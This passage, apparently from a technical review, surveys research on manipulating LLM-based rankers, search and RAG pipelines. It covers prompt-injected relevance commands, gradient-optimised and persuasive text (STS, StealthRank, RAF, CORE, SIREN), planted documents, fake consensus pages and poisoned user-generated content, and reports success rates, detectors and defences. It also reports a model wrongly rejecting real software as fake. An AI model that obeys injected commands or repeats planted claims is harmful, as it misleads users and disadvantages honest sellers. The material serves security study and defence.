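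In setwise ranking, Yin and colleagues found that the position of the injected text affected its success across whole model families. For most Qwen3 models, text that redefined relevance had a success rate about 20 percentage points higher when it was at the end of the passage. For Gemma-3 models, putting the task-replacing command at the end raised its success rate by 10 to 20 points. A likely reason is that these models give extra weight to the text that comes last.

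Longer documents seemed to weaken the attacks. Of four specialised collections, attacks worked best on DBpedia, whose entries average 50 words, followed by the biomedical collection TREC-COVID (161 words) and Touché-2020, a collection of arguments (292 words). Yin and colleagues suggest that a longer document dilutes the command. However, success rates were lowest on SciFact, whose documents average 214 words, fewer than Touché-2020's. The collections also differ in subject and in how finely the assessors graded relevance, so a proper test would vary the length of the same document. Even if dilution is real, it gives an operator little protection, since an attacker who controls a page can shorten it.

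### A family of models that resisted

All the models above are decoder-only, so they process the prompt and the answer as one sequence from left to right. Yin and colleagues also tested Flan-T5, a family of encoder-decoder models. In these models, the encoder processes each word of the input using the words both before and after it, and the decoder then generates the answer.

The two commands succeeded only about 3% of the time against Flan-T5, at both 0.8 billion and 3 billion parameters. This average covers only pairwise and setwise ranking. In listwise ranking, Flan-T5 gave no valid answers even without an attack.

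Yin's team offer two explanations, which they didn't test. Reading in both directions may stop the last words from dominating, and Flan-T5's early training, in which it filled gaps in damaged text, may have trained it to detect passages that don't fit. Flan-T5 is also older than the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models and was trained on different data, so its architecture may not be the cause. Mixture-of-experts, another type of architecture, activates only part of the network for each token. It gave no protection. The success rate averaged 85% on a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3 and 84% on the ordinary version of similar size.

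Qian's team had developed the commands on decoder-only models, and nobody in either study tried to write an attack specifically for Flan-T5. The 3% therefore measures resistance to two known commands, and an adaptive attack might do much better.

### The damage to the whole ranking

Yin and colleagues also measured nDCG@10, because a success rate doesn't measure how much worse the ranking gets for the user. The models reranked BM25's top 100 passages for each query setwise, four at a time. The researchers inserted a command into every passage that assessors had graded 0.

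| Ranker | No attack | Task replaced, command at end | Task replaced, at start | Relevance redefined, at end | Relevance redefined, at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.729 | 0.074 | 0.297 | 0.098 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.746 | 0.140 | 0.247 | 0.180 | 0.204 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.695 | 0.162 | 0.517 | 0.134 | 0.326 |
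| Flan-T5-XL | 0.695 | 0.691 | 0.699 | 0.693 | 0.714 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.243 | 0.232 | 0.229 |

Without an attack, Llama-3.3-70B ranks much better than BM25. Under attack, its nDCG falls to between 0.07 and 0.30, far below BM25's clean score. Llama-3.1-8B and Flan-T5-XL rank equally well without an attack, but only Flan-T5-XL keeps its score under attack. Its resistance is therefore not due to poor ranking, unlike Gemma-3-1B's. Flan-T5-XL's clean nDCG is about 0.05 lower than Qwen3-14B's.

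Among the decoder-only models that could rank properly, only one attacked result, Llama-3.1-8B's 0.517, stayed above 0.506. The position of the injected commands mattered more here than in the tests of single choices. Commands at the end did more damage for 14 of the 15 models, by an average of 0.11.

These figures describe a worst case, because the attacker knows which candidates are irrelevant and has injected text into all of them. Yin and colleagues call these conditions unlikely in practice. A seller normally controls only one or a few listings. If one irrelevant item with injected text takes first place in a ranking of ten equally relevant results and pushes the tenth off the page, nDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.78. Attackers would have to fill almost the whole page to bring it near 0.07.

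BM25's score of 0.506 also comes from clean text, and authors could lower it too by stuffing their pages with query words. The table alone therefore can't show how common attacks must be before BM25 becomes the better choice.

Attacks changed the model's choice more often on DBpedia than on the 2019 web queries but lowered nDCG less, so a higher success rate doesn't always mean a larger drop in nDCG either.

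### Text that a program optimises

In another line of research, a program searches for wording that raises the target's rank. This wording may not look like a command, so a filter that looks for fixed commands may miss it.

In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave the open model Llama-2 a catalogue of ten invented coffee machines and a user's request for an affordable one. The attacker wants to sell a $199 machine that the model almost never recommends. The researchers added a row of placeholder symbols to its listing, and an algorithm replaced them one by one to try to make the model put that machine first in its list. The algorithm used the model's gradients, which show how small changes in the input alter the probability of a given output.

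After 100 rounds, the machine was the top recommendation. The optimised text, which the paper calls a strategic text sequence (STS), looked like gibberish. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the listings, the text improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of runs. Shuffling the listings during the optimisation as well made the text much more reliable.

Gibberish is easy to catch with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. In *StealthRank*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025) looked for text that reads fluently, makes the model likely to name the target first, and avoids telltale words such as "recommend". Their method starts from the product's description, adjusts word probabilities in small steps with some random noise, and converts the result into words only at the end. On four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the target's average rank was between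 1.5 and 2.5 in lists of eight or ten.

RAF (Rank Anything First), described in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025), builds its text one token at a time. It uses gradients to shortlist 512 candidates for the next token, then computes each candidate's actual effect on the ranking and how naturally it continues the text. Readability gets more weight when the next word is predictable, and the ranking goal gets more when many words would fit. With Llama-3.1-8B, the target ranked highest when RAF used both goals, with an average rank of 3.7, compared with 5.0 for the ranking goal alone and 5.8 for readability alone.

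One of the optimised texts falsely said that a book had won a major literary prize, as an ordinary false advertisement might. RAF also tended to reuse stock phrases across products, such as praise for a stainless steel body. Xing and colleagues note that an operator could detect this reuse by comparing listings.

They also retested the older methods in shuffled lists, where an item without injected text should have an average rank of about 5.5. Across four models and three product types, RAF's averages ranged from 2.4 to 5.3. StealthRank's ranged from 4.3 to 7.3, so in several cases its text did worse than no text. These results are much worse than the 1.5 to 2.5 that Tang and colleagues reported for StealthRank. Xing's team explain the gap by saying that the earlier tests always put the target last in the list, but Tang and colleagues describe putting it in random positions. Until someone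 reconciles these accounts, StealthRank's original figures are hard to rely on.

All three methods need gradients, which requires access to the model's weights. An attacker without that access can optimise text on an open model and hope it works on the target model. RAF text optimised on Llama-3.1-8B gave cameras an average rank of 3.3 to 3.9 on three other small open models. On the commercial model GPT-5.1, the average was 5.8, no better than the 5.5 expected without an attack. Xing and colleagues say they don't claim to have reliably compromised commercial rankers.

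### Attacks that learn from the target's answers

Attackers don't need the target model's weights if they can submit queries to it and see how it ranks their item. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents three attacks, together called CORE. One optimises a short string that makes no sense to a reader, using gradients from a "shadow model" instead of the target. The shadow model is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with a few of the target's rankings in its prompt as examples to imitate.

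The other two use a language model to write the injected text. It drafts an argument for the ranking the attacker wants, and the attacker adds the draft to the listing and asks the target model for a ranking. If the result isn't close enough to the desired order, the writing model revises the text and the attacker tries again. In one version the text reads like a shopper weighing the options, and in the other like a review by someone who has bought the product.

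Jin and colleagues tested CORE on Amazon search results from 15 product categories, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3 as targets. The researchers always tried to promote the last of ten items, which never reached the top five without an attack. The best of the three methods moved it into the top five in 91.4% of tests and into first place in 80.3%. Readable text worked far better than strings. For beauty products on GPT-4o, fake reviews moved the item into first place 85% of the time, compared with 37% for strings.

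These results come from the attackers' own benchmark, where the competing items are known and fixed. A real seller can't be sure which rivals will appear next to the listing, so attacks would probably succeed less often.

Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, tested two more recent models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked each model for the best restaurants, hotels or tours in a named city and saved the web pages it found. An attacking model then edited the saved copy of one page to promote a particular business, and the tested model answered again from the same pages in the same order. The attacking model had up to 20 attempts and received the new ranking after each one. In each trial it could use one of 23 techniques, such as a claim in the visible text, a command in an image description or an encoded claim in the page's metadata.

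The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials and in none of the 160 control runs with unedited pages. The researchers replayed each successful edit ten times in fresh sessions, and the business took first place again in 94% of replays on Haiku and 58% on Sonnet. The 50% success rate across all trials is not a general one, because the trials cover only four queries and the later ones used only techniques that had done well earlier. In the first batch, which included all 23 techniques, the rate was 43%.

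False claims worked much better than commands. In the page's visible text, false claims and made-up rankings reached first place in 10 of 12 trials, compared with 2 of 12 for commands. Sonnet sometimes flagged a command as an embedded instruction and named the page it came from, but neither model consistently flagged false claims as manipulation.

In one trial, the attacker put invented review statistics into the link and image descriptions of a tour operator's website. This moved the operator up to second place, and Sonnet wrote that the operator "markets itself as" top-rated. Two attempts later, the operator ranked first, and Sonnet presented the invented statistics as fact.

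This differs sharply from the tests by Qian's and Yin's teams, in which blunt commands often worked more than 90% of the time. Newer models may have learned to ignore commands but still be influenced by claims. However, the comparison can't establish this, because the Claude models also had to weigh about 14 full web pages rather than two to four short passages.

Repeated attempts greatly increased the success rate. Only 12 of the 124 trials succeeded on the first attempt. In the first batch on Sonnet, none of the 46 trials succeeded on the first attempt, but 12 had succeeded by the twentieth. An operator who tried each attack only once would have missed all 12 of these later successes. The search used an average of about 3.6 million model tokens per trial.

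| Attack | What the search aims for | Access the attacker needs | Newest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS (Kumar and Lakkaraju) | An answer that begins with the target | Model weights | Llama-2 |
| StealthRank (Tang and colleagues) | Rank, fluency and no suspicious words | Model weights | Llama-3.1-8B and similar |
| RAF (Xing and colleagues) | Rank and readability, token by token | Weights of the target or of a similar model | GPT-5.1, without success |
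| CORE (Jin and colleagues) | A ranking close to the one the attacker wants | Sample rankings, or repeated queries to the target | Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and similar |
| SIREN (Caville and colleagues) | First place, using one permitted technique | Control of one page, and repeated queries to the target | Claude Sonnet 5 |

None of these targets, nor any of the models that Qian's and Yin's teams attacked, is among the strongest available in December 2026. Success rates on newer models could be higher or lower. Still, a false claim on a web page regularly fooled Sonnet 5, which is a reason to test a newer model before relying on its rankings.

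### Does it help to score each item alone?

Qian's and Yin's teams tested only ranking methods in which the model compares items, because the injected commands tell the model which item to choose. Some researchers also use pointwise scoring in relevance judges, models that grade search results in place of human assessors.

Caville and colleagues cite *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) as an earlier study of injected content that deceives retrievers, rerankers and judges. The injected text doesn't have to be in English. In tests with eight languages and two open models, text built around the query inflated relevance grades and bypassed existing defences against prompt injection.

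Scoring each item alone limits the damage that one item's injected text can do. In the headphones example, nDCG fell to 0.70 when the phone case D took first place and A, B and C kept their order behind it. D's text can't do more harm than this to a pointwise ranking. A listwise model might return the reverse order, D, C, B, A, which has an nDCG of 0.61. The difference is modest because most of the harm comes from the phone case being at the top. Ten sellers who inject text into their listings can still fill the first page, since each can raise the score of their own item.

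Pointwise scoring helps more clearly against attacks that disparage a competitor. If D's text contains the claim that A falls apart in the rain, that claim isn't in a pointwise model's input when it scores A. In SIREN's tour operator trial, the invented statistics compared the operator favourably with named rivals. Under pointwise scoring, such a comparison could still raise the operator's score but couldn't lower the rivals' scores.

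It is less clear whether pointwise scoring makes first place easier or harder to reach. The injected item needs only a high score and doesn't have to win a direct comparison. But if several good items already score close to the maximum, even a perfect score barely puts it ahead of them. Finding out would require running the same attack on the same items with pointwise and listwise rankers.

When the model's influence is capped, pointwise scoring also reduces the lead an item needs to stay ahead of a rival. Suppose the model can add at most 0.1 to an item's score. If a rival's text can reduce the item's model term to zero, the item needs a lead of more than 0.1 in the rest of the score. If the model scores each item alone, the rival's text can't change that term, so an item with a model term of 0.08 only needs a lead of more than 0.02.

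## Experiments on complete search pipelines

The experiments on single ranking models were fixed-context tests, in which the researchers chose the list that the model read, so the retriever couldn't drop an item because of the text they added to it. In an end-to-end test, researchers put the attacked version of an item into the collection and run the whole search again. The attack then succeeds only if the retriever still selects the item, the reranker places it high enough for the generator to read it, and the generator recommends it. A fixed-context test assumes the first condition is met, and often the second as well.

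### Seven attacks on an Amazon search pipeline

In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the pipeline from the headphones example, in which the reranker reads ten products, the generator reads five and the shopper gets three recommendations. They took the queries from a public Amazon collection in which people had labelled products as exact matches, substitutes, complements or irrelevant. They kept only queries with at least 40 labelled products, then drew 200 for BM25 and 200 for dense retrieval. Qwen3-8B was both the reranker and the generator.

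In each run they attacked one product, which the clean pipeline had ranked sixth or tenth. The generator reads only the top five, so it could not recommend that product without an attack.

Six of the seven attacks were also used in the tests of single models: the fixed command that redefines relevance, the reasoning and review versions of CORE, and the gradient-based STS, StealthRank and RAF. The seventh, TAP, uses a language model to revise the injected text, as CORE does, but develops several drafts in parallel. The researchers computed the text for the three gradient-based attacks on Qwen3-8B itself, which gave those attacks the best possible conditions.

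The table shows the results for products that started in tenth place, as a percentage of all attempts, averaged over the two retrievers. For the last column, the researchers skipped the retriever but kept the reranker.

| Attack | Retriever keeps the product | Product reaches the generator | Generator recommends it | Generator recommends it, fixed context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE, reasoning | 95 | 68 | 54 | 50 |
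| CORE, review | 92 | 61 | 47 | 55 |
| TAP | 88 | 43 | 40 | 57 |
| Fixed command | 59 | 21 | 15 | 44 |
| RAF | 77 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| StealthRank | 77 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| STS | 71 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The fixed command's recommendation rate fell the most, from 44% in fixed-context runs to 15% in end-to-end runs. TAP lost most of its products at the reranker, which put fewer than half of the retrieved products into the top five. The generator then recommended 94% of the products that reached it.

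The 94% figure can mislead because it counts only attempts that survived the earlier stages. By this measure, TAP looks stronger than CORE's reasoning text, which scored 79%, although TAP got fewer products recommended overall. *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises researchers to use the original number of attempts as the denominator at every stage. It also warns against ranking fixed-context and end-to-end rates from different studies together.

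CORE's developers reported that it reached first place in 80% of tests, while Yin's team found that it reached the top three about half the time. The pipeline doesn't explain the whole difference, because CORE also reached only 50% to 55% in Yin's fixed-context runs. The two studies used different target models, and the 80% figure is based on the best of three methods for each test.

The gradient-based attacks rarely worked in the fixed-context runs either. Even when the researchers gave the list directly to the generator, it recommended the attacked product in at most 14% of runs, so the pipeline can't be the reason these attacks failed.

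Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overstated the threat. Their results for products starting in tenth place support this: average success across the seven attacks fell from 30% with a fixed context to 23% end to end. For products starting in sixth place, however, both averages were about 33%. The fixed command's success rate still fell from 45% to 29% end to end, but the rate for CORE's reasoning text rose from 56% to 70%, and the rate for its review text rose from 58% to 66%. How much a fixed-context test overstates the threat therefore depends on the attack and the product's starting rank.

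### What the retriever removes and the reranker adds

On average, the retriever dropped about a fifth of the attacked products that started in tenth place and about an eighth of those that started in sixth. It dropped them because the injected text made their listings worse matches for the query, not because it detected anything suspicious.

The BM25 formula shows how this happens. With $k_1$ at 1.2 and *b* at 0.75, a query word that appears once in a listing of average length has a multiplier of 1. If a seller adds a command that doubles the length of the listing without using the word, the multiplier falls to 2.2 / 3.1, or 0.71. A product that was barely in the top ten could easily drop out. In Yin's experiment, BM25 kept only about half of the products with the fixed command, and dense retrieval kept 68%.

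If the added text is just as long but uses the query word three more times, the multiplier rises to 8.8 / 6.1, or 1.44, and the attack improves the listing's score. CORE's reasoning text benefits from this because the examples it imitates repeat the shopper's request. The reasoning text was the only attack from tenth place that did clearly better end to end than with a fixed context. It worked even better with dense retrieval, where the product ranked about 2.2 places higher than with BM25 on the 55 queries that both samples shared.

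Retrieval is a much stronger filter against text unrelated to the query. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) added a general-purpose command to 11 document collections, and dense retrieval never returned it in the top five. In Yin's experiment, the command was instead part of a product listing that already matched the query.

But an attacker can get past this filter. Chang and colleagues used a program to search for a string of about ten tokens that makes a text look similar to a chosen query. When they put the string in front of a planted text, the retriever returned that text for nearly every query in most collections. The search cost as little as $0.21 per query, but it requires access to the retriever's text-encoding model or a similar one. A string optimised on one small model worked only 10% of the time on a model from OpenAI.

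In Yin's pipeline, the retriever reduced attack success but the reranker increased it. To isolate the reranker's effect, the researchers fixed the ten candidates and compared giving them directly to the generator with reranking them first. The generator received all ten in both cases. Reranking raised attack success by an average of 16.5 percentage points overall and 25.5 points for the fixed command, CORE and TAP. The injected persuasion or commands caused the reranker to move the product up, so it appeared near the top of the list given to the generator.

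Cutting the list to five products reduced the attacks' gains by 4.6 points on average. TAP lost 17 points because the reranker often left its product between sixth and tenth place. The fixed command lost almost nothing because it usually either got its product into the top five or had no effect on the generator anyway.

The two models also responded differently to position. Yin and colleagues moved an attacked product from sixth to tenth in the input and left the other eight products where they were. With the fixed command, the share of originally tenth-ranked products that the reranker put in its top three rose from 31% to 66%. The generator did the opposite, recommending products with CORE's review text in 40% of runs when they were sixth in its input and 30% when they were tenth.

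This makes CORE's gain from retrieval harder to explain, because a product that the retriever moves up should lose some of its advantage with a reranker that favours attacked items near the end. The experiment shows that the gain occurred, but not exactly how the stages combined to produce it.

Injected text may fail even when it reaches the generator. A small follow-up test in *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used 104 selected pages with planted instructions, all of which reached the top five. The test confirmed no case in which either of two small models carried out the instruction, although a few answers were ambiguous.

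### How far the Amazon results apply

The researchers chose Qwen3-8B partly because they already knew it was vulnerable. They used it as both the reranker and the generator, so text that influences the reranker has a good chance of influencing the generator too. A shop that used models from two different developers might not have this weakness.

The models received only each product's title and bullet points. Real shops also have ratings, sales figures and seller histories, which are harder for a seller to fake. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates may therefore be too high for shops that use such signals. The signals would help most if ordinary code combined them into the ranking. If the shop only adds them to the language model's input, an injected argument could still lead the model to disregard them.

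Other choices probably made the attacks look weaker. CORE had only five rounds of revision, the same small model wrote the text, and the researchers didn't design any new attack for the full pipeline. A determined seller could use a stronger model and test each draft against the live shop.

The success rates also apply only to products that already ranked sixth or tenth for the query. A phone case outside the first thousand results for running headphones would first have to be retrieved. On the other hand, the table doesn't show how often an attack made a product one of three recommendations, which is easier than putting it first.

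### Detectors trained on the same attacks

Yin and colleagues also tested whether a detector could catch the injected text. They measured F1, which combines the share of attacked listings that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector has an F1 of 100%.

None of the three ready-made detectors worked well across the attacks. With equal numbers of attacked and clean listings, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 had an F1 of 96% on the fixed command and 81% on STS's gibberish, but no more than 0.5% on CORE and TAP. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 11% on CORE, and more than half of its alarms were false. Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 1% on CORE and 42% on TAP. The detectors therefore mostly missed the two attacks that worked best in the pipeline. This makes sense for CORE, which relies on persuasion and doesn't need a command.

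The researchers then trained Prompt Guard 2 further on attacked and clean listings from 104 queries. Its average F1 on new queries was 97%. On the pipeline's actual top-ten lists, where about one listing in ten was attacked, the average fell to 81%, and 29% of its alarms were false.

Most of this fall comes from the larger number of clean listings. The results for CORE imply that the detector caught nearly every attacked listing and also flagged roughly 4% of clean ones. In lists with one attacked and nine clean products, that is about one false alarm for every three correct ones. If only one listing in a thousand were attacked, the same 4% would produce about 40 false alarms for each correct one, and a shop that automatically removed flagged products would mostly remove those of honest sellers.

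The 97% also comes from testing the detector on the same seven attacks it was trained on, applied to different products, so it doesn't measure protection against manipulation in general. CORE's text follows a template with recognisable headings and phrases, and the detector may have learned that template. Yin and colleagues take the result as evidence that current attacks are easy to detect, which is fair for attacks that nobody has changed in response. They didn't test an attacker who revises the text until it passes the detector.

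### Attacks built to pass a reranker

Many pipelines rerank passages with a cross-encoder instead of a chatbot-style model. A cross-encoder is a smaller network that takes the query and one passage together as input and outputs a relevance score. This score is still not deterministic, because a trained language model computes it from the text. But a cross-encoder doesn't follow instructions, so a command to put a passage first is mostly irrelevant text to it.

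In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested such rerankers in systems that answer factual questions. For each question, they planted five documents supporting a particular wrong answer. The retriever fetched 100 candidates, and the reranker chose five for the generator. The researchers had trained the reranker only on ordinary questions and passages, with no examples of attacks.

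The table gives the percentage of questions on which the system gave the attacker's answer, for one question collection with Llama3-8B as the generator.

| Planted text | No reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| A plain command to give the wrong answer | 67 | 2 |
| A claim that the correct answer is out of date | 86 | 3 |
| The question followed by a false passage | 73 | 35 |
| A false passage written to suit rerankers | 92 | 63 |
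| The same passage with a few characters changed | 82 | 72 |

The cross-encoder filtered out the first two attacks very well, unlike the language-model reranker in Yin's pipeline. But another step may explain part of this result. Many planted documents begin with the target question to help them get retrieved, and Yang's team cancelled this advantage by appending the question to every candidate before reranking. The table doesn't separate the effect of this step from that of the cross-encoder.

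The last two rows show attacks that took the reranker into account. For the first, a language model wrote a focused, confident, encyclopedia-style passage that presented the wrong answer as fact. Rerankers score passages by how well they answer the question, and this passage answered it, though incorrectly. This attack required no access to the target system. For the second, Yang and colleagues used the reranker's weights to find small spelling changes that raised each document's score, changing about five characters per document, or roughly 1% of the text.

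A single planted document still succeeded on 59% of questions in this collection and 32% in another. Replacing dense retrieval with BM25 reduced the success rate of the five-document attack from 72% to 49%. One published defence reduced the attack's success rate to 69% but made the system about seven times slower, and another reduced it to 48% but made the system about five times slower.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*. Their pipeline also cut documents into chunks of 128 to 512 characters before retrieval, as many real systems do. This can separate the part of a planted text that matches the query from the part that carries the false answer. Three earlier attacks succeeded 84% to 96% of the time with a retriever alone, but only 12% to 37% of the time after the researchers added chunking and a reranker. They also designed an attack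 for the whole pipeline, using planted text that makes sense in every chunk on its own, and it succeeded 89% to 96% of the time. When they designed the attack without accounting for the reranker, its success rate fell to about 56%.

Not every older attack fails this badly. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), the planted passages keep the meaning of ordinary text, and a cross-encoder only reduced their rate of reaching the top ten from 85% to 73%.

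These systems answered questions rather than recommending products, so their success rates can't be compared directly with Yin's. But they make the Amazon results less reassuring, since an attack that fails in a complete pipeline may fail only because its author never tested it on one.

### Planted records that are true

The attacks above each add a command, a falsehood or a slanted argument. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted pages that contained none of these. They took a benchmark question, changed one detail so that it had a different answer, and added pages that correctly answered the new question. For example, one benchmark question asked how many studio albums the singer Mercedes Sosa released between 2000 and 2009, and the planted page gave the number for 2001 to 2009.

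The researchers tested Tongyi DeepResearch, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, three models that search the web over several steps. Each model answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, three times with ordinary search results and three times with ten planted records among the candidates. A dense reranker compared every result, planted or not, with the search query and kept only the top ten.

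Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Tongyi DeepResearch had the largest drop, from 69.3% to 52.0%. The models gave the planted answer 5% to 36% of the time, though the 36% comes from three runs with very different results.

The effect depended heavily on how the model used its search results. On the benchmark with the largest drop, the researchers examined 100 runs for each of two models, and planted records appeared in the results of every run. Tongyi DeepResearch opened at least one of these records in 74 runs, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in two. Gemini's accuracy fell by 3.3 points on that benchmark but rose from 43.0% to 52.3% on another, because a true fact about a similar question can be a useful clue.

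A page can be free of instructions and false claims but still be wrong for a particular question. An instruction detector or a fact-checker would find nothing to flag, and a score based on source and date wouldn't reject the page if it came from a trusted site. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a seller could exploit this with an honest product page that closely matches a request but fails one of its requirements, such as a page for sweatproof headphones when the request is for waterproof ones.

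Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about real search. The researchers simulated the planted web pages instead of publishing them, so they did not test whether a search engine would index the pages or whether the pages' lack of reputation would count against them. People also checked 40 of the rewritten questions and could confirm the new answer for only 34, so some of the planted "facts" may have been false.

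Zhang's team also tried a simple defence on GPT-5 mini, telling it to keep the original question's requirements fixed and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supports before using it. The share of runs in which it gave the planted answer fell from 20.7% to 14.3%, but its accuracy with the planted records rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%.

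## Experiments that weight sources and dates

The pipelines in the previous section ranked items by their text and ignored who published them and when. Other researchers have added sources and dates to the ranking, and their results depend on where this information comes from. A model can infer a source's standing or age from the page, which the attacker writes, or software can look these up in records that the attacker can't edit.

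### When the model judges the source

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested how 13 language models respond to pages that merely look authoritative. Each model answered 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology by searching the web and recommending a product or service. The researchers replaced the top one or top three real Google results with fabricated pages promoting a particular brand. They assumed an attacker who could publish new pages but did not control real government, university or encyclopedia sites.

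Commands hidden in a page's code succeeded 0.3% of the time on average. A single page posing as an institution, with invented credentials and academic formatting, succeeded 14% of the time. The rate was 25% when three pages posed as different kinds of source, such as an institution and a news outlet, and separately recommended the same brand. It rose to 37% when a review cited the fake institution and a forum post cited both.

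These averages combine models with very different results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the brand, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31% of all attacks and in 73% of those with a false consensus. Sonnet's result doesn't prove that it is immune, because the researchers prepared the attack texts in advance and didn't revise them after a failure. Repeated revision eventually worked on the later Sonnet 5 in Caville and colleagues' trials.

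On Gemini 3 Flash, the false-consensus attack succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Extra copies of the same institutional page made little difference, and neither did the position of the fabricated results in the list. The success rate depended on the number of apparently separate publishers, although a single attacker was behind every page.

An operator who assigns source weights from a list avoids this error, because the fake institute's address isn't on the list. In the earlier news example, its page would get the same weight of 0.2 as the unknown blog, whatever credentials it displays. Two more pages at 0.2 don't raise its score, as long as the formula scores each page separately. But a real institute that is missing from the list also gets 0.2. Models can make this mistake too. In tests without any attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a real software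 tool or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in 8 of 10 cases.

### A credibility score built from links between documents

Nobody can list every source by hand, so Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *AuthRank*, compute credibility from the documents themselves. They designed the score for threat intelligence, the reports that security teams share about hackers and their tools. Many of these reports describe something new, so their content is hard to verify.

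The method first links documents. For each pair with similar text, the language model Gemma 2 reads both and rates from 0 to 1 how far the later one continues the discussion in the earlier one. The rating is the strength of a link from the later document to the earlier one, which works like a citation. The researchers prefer inferred links to real citations because threat reports rarely contain citations, and because an author may cite a report to refute it.

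PageRank then turns the links into scores:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1-\beta}{n} + \beta \sum_{j} \frac{w_{ji}}{\sum_k w_{jk}}\,\alpha_j$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the score of document *i*, *n* is the number of documents, $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the link from *j* to *i*, and $\beta$ is 0.85. Each document starts with a small equal share and passes 85% of its own score to the documents it links to, in proportion to link strength.

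Jia and colleagues then adjust each score for the document's age. A document keeps its full score for a set period, then loses 1% of the original score per month, so it reaches zero 100 months later. Next, they add the average score of earlier documents by the same authors, which helps a new report by an established author. Finally, they rescale the totals to run from 0 to 1.

The system fetches the 2*k* passages most similar to the question, then keeps the *k* with the highest credibility scores. The language model receives these passages with their scores and an instruction to take the scores into account.

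The researchers tested this on MS MARCO, a collection of questions and web passages, with one to five passages planted per question to support a wrong answer. Accuracy rose by about 10 to 15 percentage points in most cases. MS MARCO has no dates or authors, so the test didn't cover the decay or author credibility. Dates also help determine which way a link points, and the researchers don't explain how they chose the direction without them.

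The threat-intelligence test had only five questions and about 300 excerpts, with ten planted passages for each question. The system answered four questions correctly. For those four, the highest-scoring genuine source scored between 0.85 and 0.94, and the highest-scoring planted passage between 0.25 and 0.33. For the fifth question, the search returned only planted passages, none of which scored above 0.22, and the model declined to answer. Jia and colleagues call these cases illustrative.

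A small example, without the age and author adjustments, shows how the score works and how it can fail. Report B links to report A. Report C, a new and genuine report, links to A with strength 0.6 and to B with strength 0.2. P is a planted report with no links. The attacker then publishes two follow-ups that Gemma classifies as continuing only P.

| Report | Score at first | Score after the two follow-ups |
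|---|---|---|
| A, the oldest | 0.1001 | 0.0667 |
| B | 0.0455 | 0.0303 |
| C, honest and new | 0.0375 | 0.0250 |
| P, planted | 0.0375 | 0.0675 |

At first P ties for last place with C, because nothing links to either. The score can't distinguish a planted report from an honest new one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this matters in threat intelligence, where the first report of an attack is often the most valuable, and that they didn't measure how often the score ranks true reports too low. Author credibility helps only if the author already has documents in the collection.

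After the two follow-ups, P has the highest score. The planted passages in the researchers' own tests gained no such advantage, but the researchers assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the score. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) illustrates how much this assumption matters. Its defence combines a document filter, reranking by trust and a vote among three language models, and it cut the success rate of one published attack from 79% to 1%. But an attacker who changed only the formatting of the planted documents got all 500 past the filter, and planted text could also distort the reranking and the vote.

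AuthRank also relies on model judgement both before and after its fixed scoring formula. Gemma first infers the links from text that the attacker may have written. Jia and colleagues noticed false links between clean and malicious documents, which arose largely because the malicious ones also contained true facts. After scoring, the answering model has to follow the instruction about the scores, and injected text could include an instruction to ignore the scores. The formula itself relies on publication dates. If the system accepts the date stated in a report, an attacker can backdate a planted report so that honest reports with later dates count as support for it.

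A fixed rule can work without inferred links. *GEO-Flag* (2026) describes a system that audits the addresses cited in web content. It uses a fixed table to rate verifiability as high, medium or low, based on the page's accessibility and the publisher's tier, which reflects accountability and editorial control. Anyone can check such a rule, but it rates the publisher, which may not have written the text.

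### Strangers on a trusted site

Deep-research agents are programs that run many web searches and write a report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) ran three open-source agents on 176 questions about 11 topics, such as antivirus software and restaurants. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were user-generated content, mostly from Reddit. The same pages came up repeatedly, and one YouTube video appeared for 11 questions about comparing products.

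An attacker can therefore add text to one popular page without knowing what users will ask. For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often. They intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the page's short excerpt to promote an invented business or product. The real page stayed unchanged.

| Agent | Runs that received the planted text | Reports that cited the page | Reports that named the invented business or product | Reports that named it, among runs that received the text |
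|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 55% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 34% | 22% | 38% |

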